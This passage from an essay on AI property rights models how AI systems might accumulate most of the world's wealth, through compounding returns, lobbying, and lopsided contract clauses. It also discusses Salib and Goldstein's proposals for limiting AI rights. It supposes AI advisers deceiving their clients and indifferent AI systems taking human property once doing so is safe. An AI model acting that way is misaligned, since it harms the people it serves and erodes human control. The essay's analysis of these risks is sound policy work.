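Contracts could also transfer property a little at a time. A person might agree to exchange shares for an income without noticing a clause, deep in a long contract, that let the other party reduce the payments. Courts can cancel some grossly unfair contracts today, but judges would struggle to do so if they did not understand the clause either. People could hire their own AI advisers, but they would have to trust them, as the Osage had to trust their guardians. An adviser capable of detecting such a clause might also be capable of deceiving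 its client.

Finally, AI systems could lobby to change the law. Denying them the vote would not prevent this, since companies cannot vote either and still influence legislation. AI systems could ask, for example, for weaker protection for small shareholders, or for higher inflation, which would reduce the real value of any fixed payment.

The enclosure of common land in England shows how much people can lose in this way. Between 1604 and 1914 Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts covering about a fifth of the country. Large landowners promoted most of them. Villagers with a legal right to graze animals on the commons usually received a plot of land instead, but the cost of fencing it forced some to sell. Those who had used the commons only by custom often received nothing. Enclosure probably raised farm output, and the landowners' property remained as secure as before.

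### A stake in the law and a growing share of wealth

Letting AI systems own property gives them something to lose if the law collapses. It also lets them build up wealth, and Zvi expects them to end up with all the capital even if they never steal any. But he also thinks AI systems that could not own anything would find it hard to do business.

Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth. Their holdings grow by 30% a year because they reinvest nearly everything, while people's grow by 10%. AI systems would own half of all wealth after about 28 years and 99% after about 55. People's share would shrink without any theft, and after 55 years they would be about 190 times as rich as at the start.

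Salib and Goldstein accept some of this loss in their Windfall Trust essay on AI rights. They argue that people would eventually gain even if AI systems consumed half of all resources, because giving AI workers their freedom would make the economy grow faster. If growth rose from 3% to 5% a year, the economy would be twice as large after 36 years as it would otherwise have been, and people's half would be worth as much as the whole of the slower-growing economy. This works only if the AI systems' share stops at about half. The essay's proposed tax on AI wealth might help, but a government could find it hard to collect from AI systems that owned most of the economy.

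If the wealth gap grows until people own only 1% of all wealth, AI systems would have little to gain by taking it. But they would also lose little if human investors panicked, and they would need fewer deals with people. Shared ownership would protect human property most early on, when AI systems already had a lot to lose and people still owned much of what those systems depended on.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems some rights, including the rights to copy themselves freely and to improve themselves without human oversight. They would also require AI systems to report how they used their computing power. These limits are meant to stop AI systems from becoming strong enough to attack at little risk, and would probably also slow dilution. People would have to enforce the limits against systems that were getting richer every year.

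### AI systems that care and AI systems that do not

If AI systems are indifferent to people, as assumed so far, they would respect human property only while doing so served their own goals. It would serve those goals only under demanding conditions: there must be many systems of similar strength, no easy way to exclude humans from the rules, and no lawful way to obtain the same wealth.

AI systems that cared about the law for its own sake would respect people's property rights even when they could safely profit from taking the property. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe (lead author of the Windfall Clause) and others to train AI systems to want to obey the law. This would protect people against theft, but it would not help the family whose land tax was $900,000.

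AI systems that cared about people would not let that family starve. They would also support someone who had sold their shares years ago or had never owned any, so property would matter much less. They might override some property rights, such as by taking a billionaire's land to house people who had none. People's incomes would then depend on the AI systems' values. Developers have some influence over those values now, but nobody yet knows how to instil them reliably or ensure that later systems keep them.

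The AI population could also be mixed. If a third of AI systems were willing to defend people, the others would have to fight their equals to take human property, and might decide it wasn't worth the trouble. But systems that spent part of their income on people would have less to reinvest. Unless they had some other advantage, they would grow more slowly than the indifferent ones, and their ability to protect people would shrink with their share of the economy.
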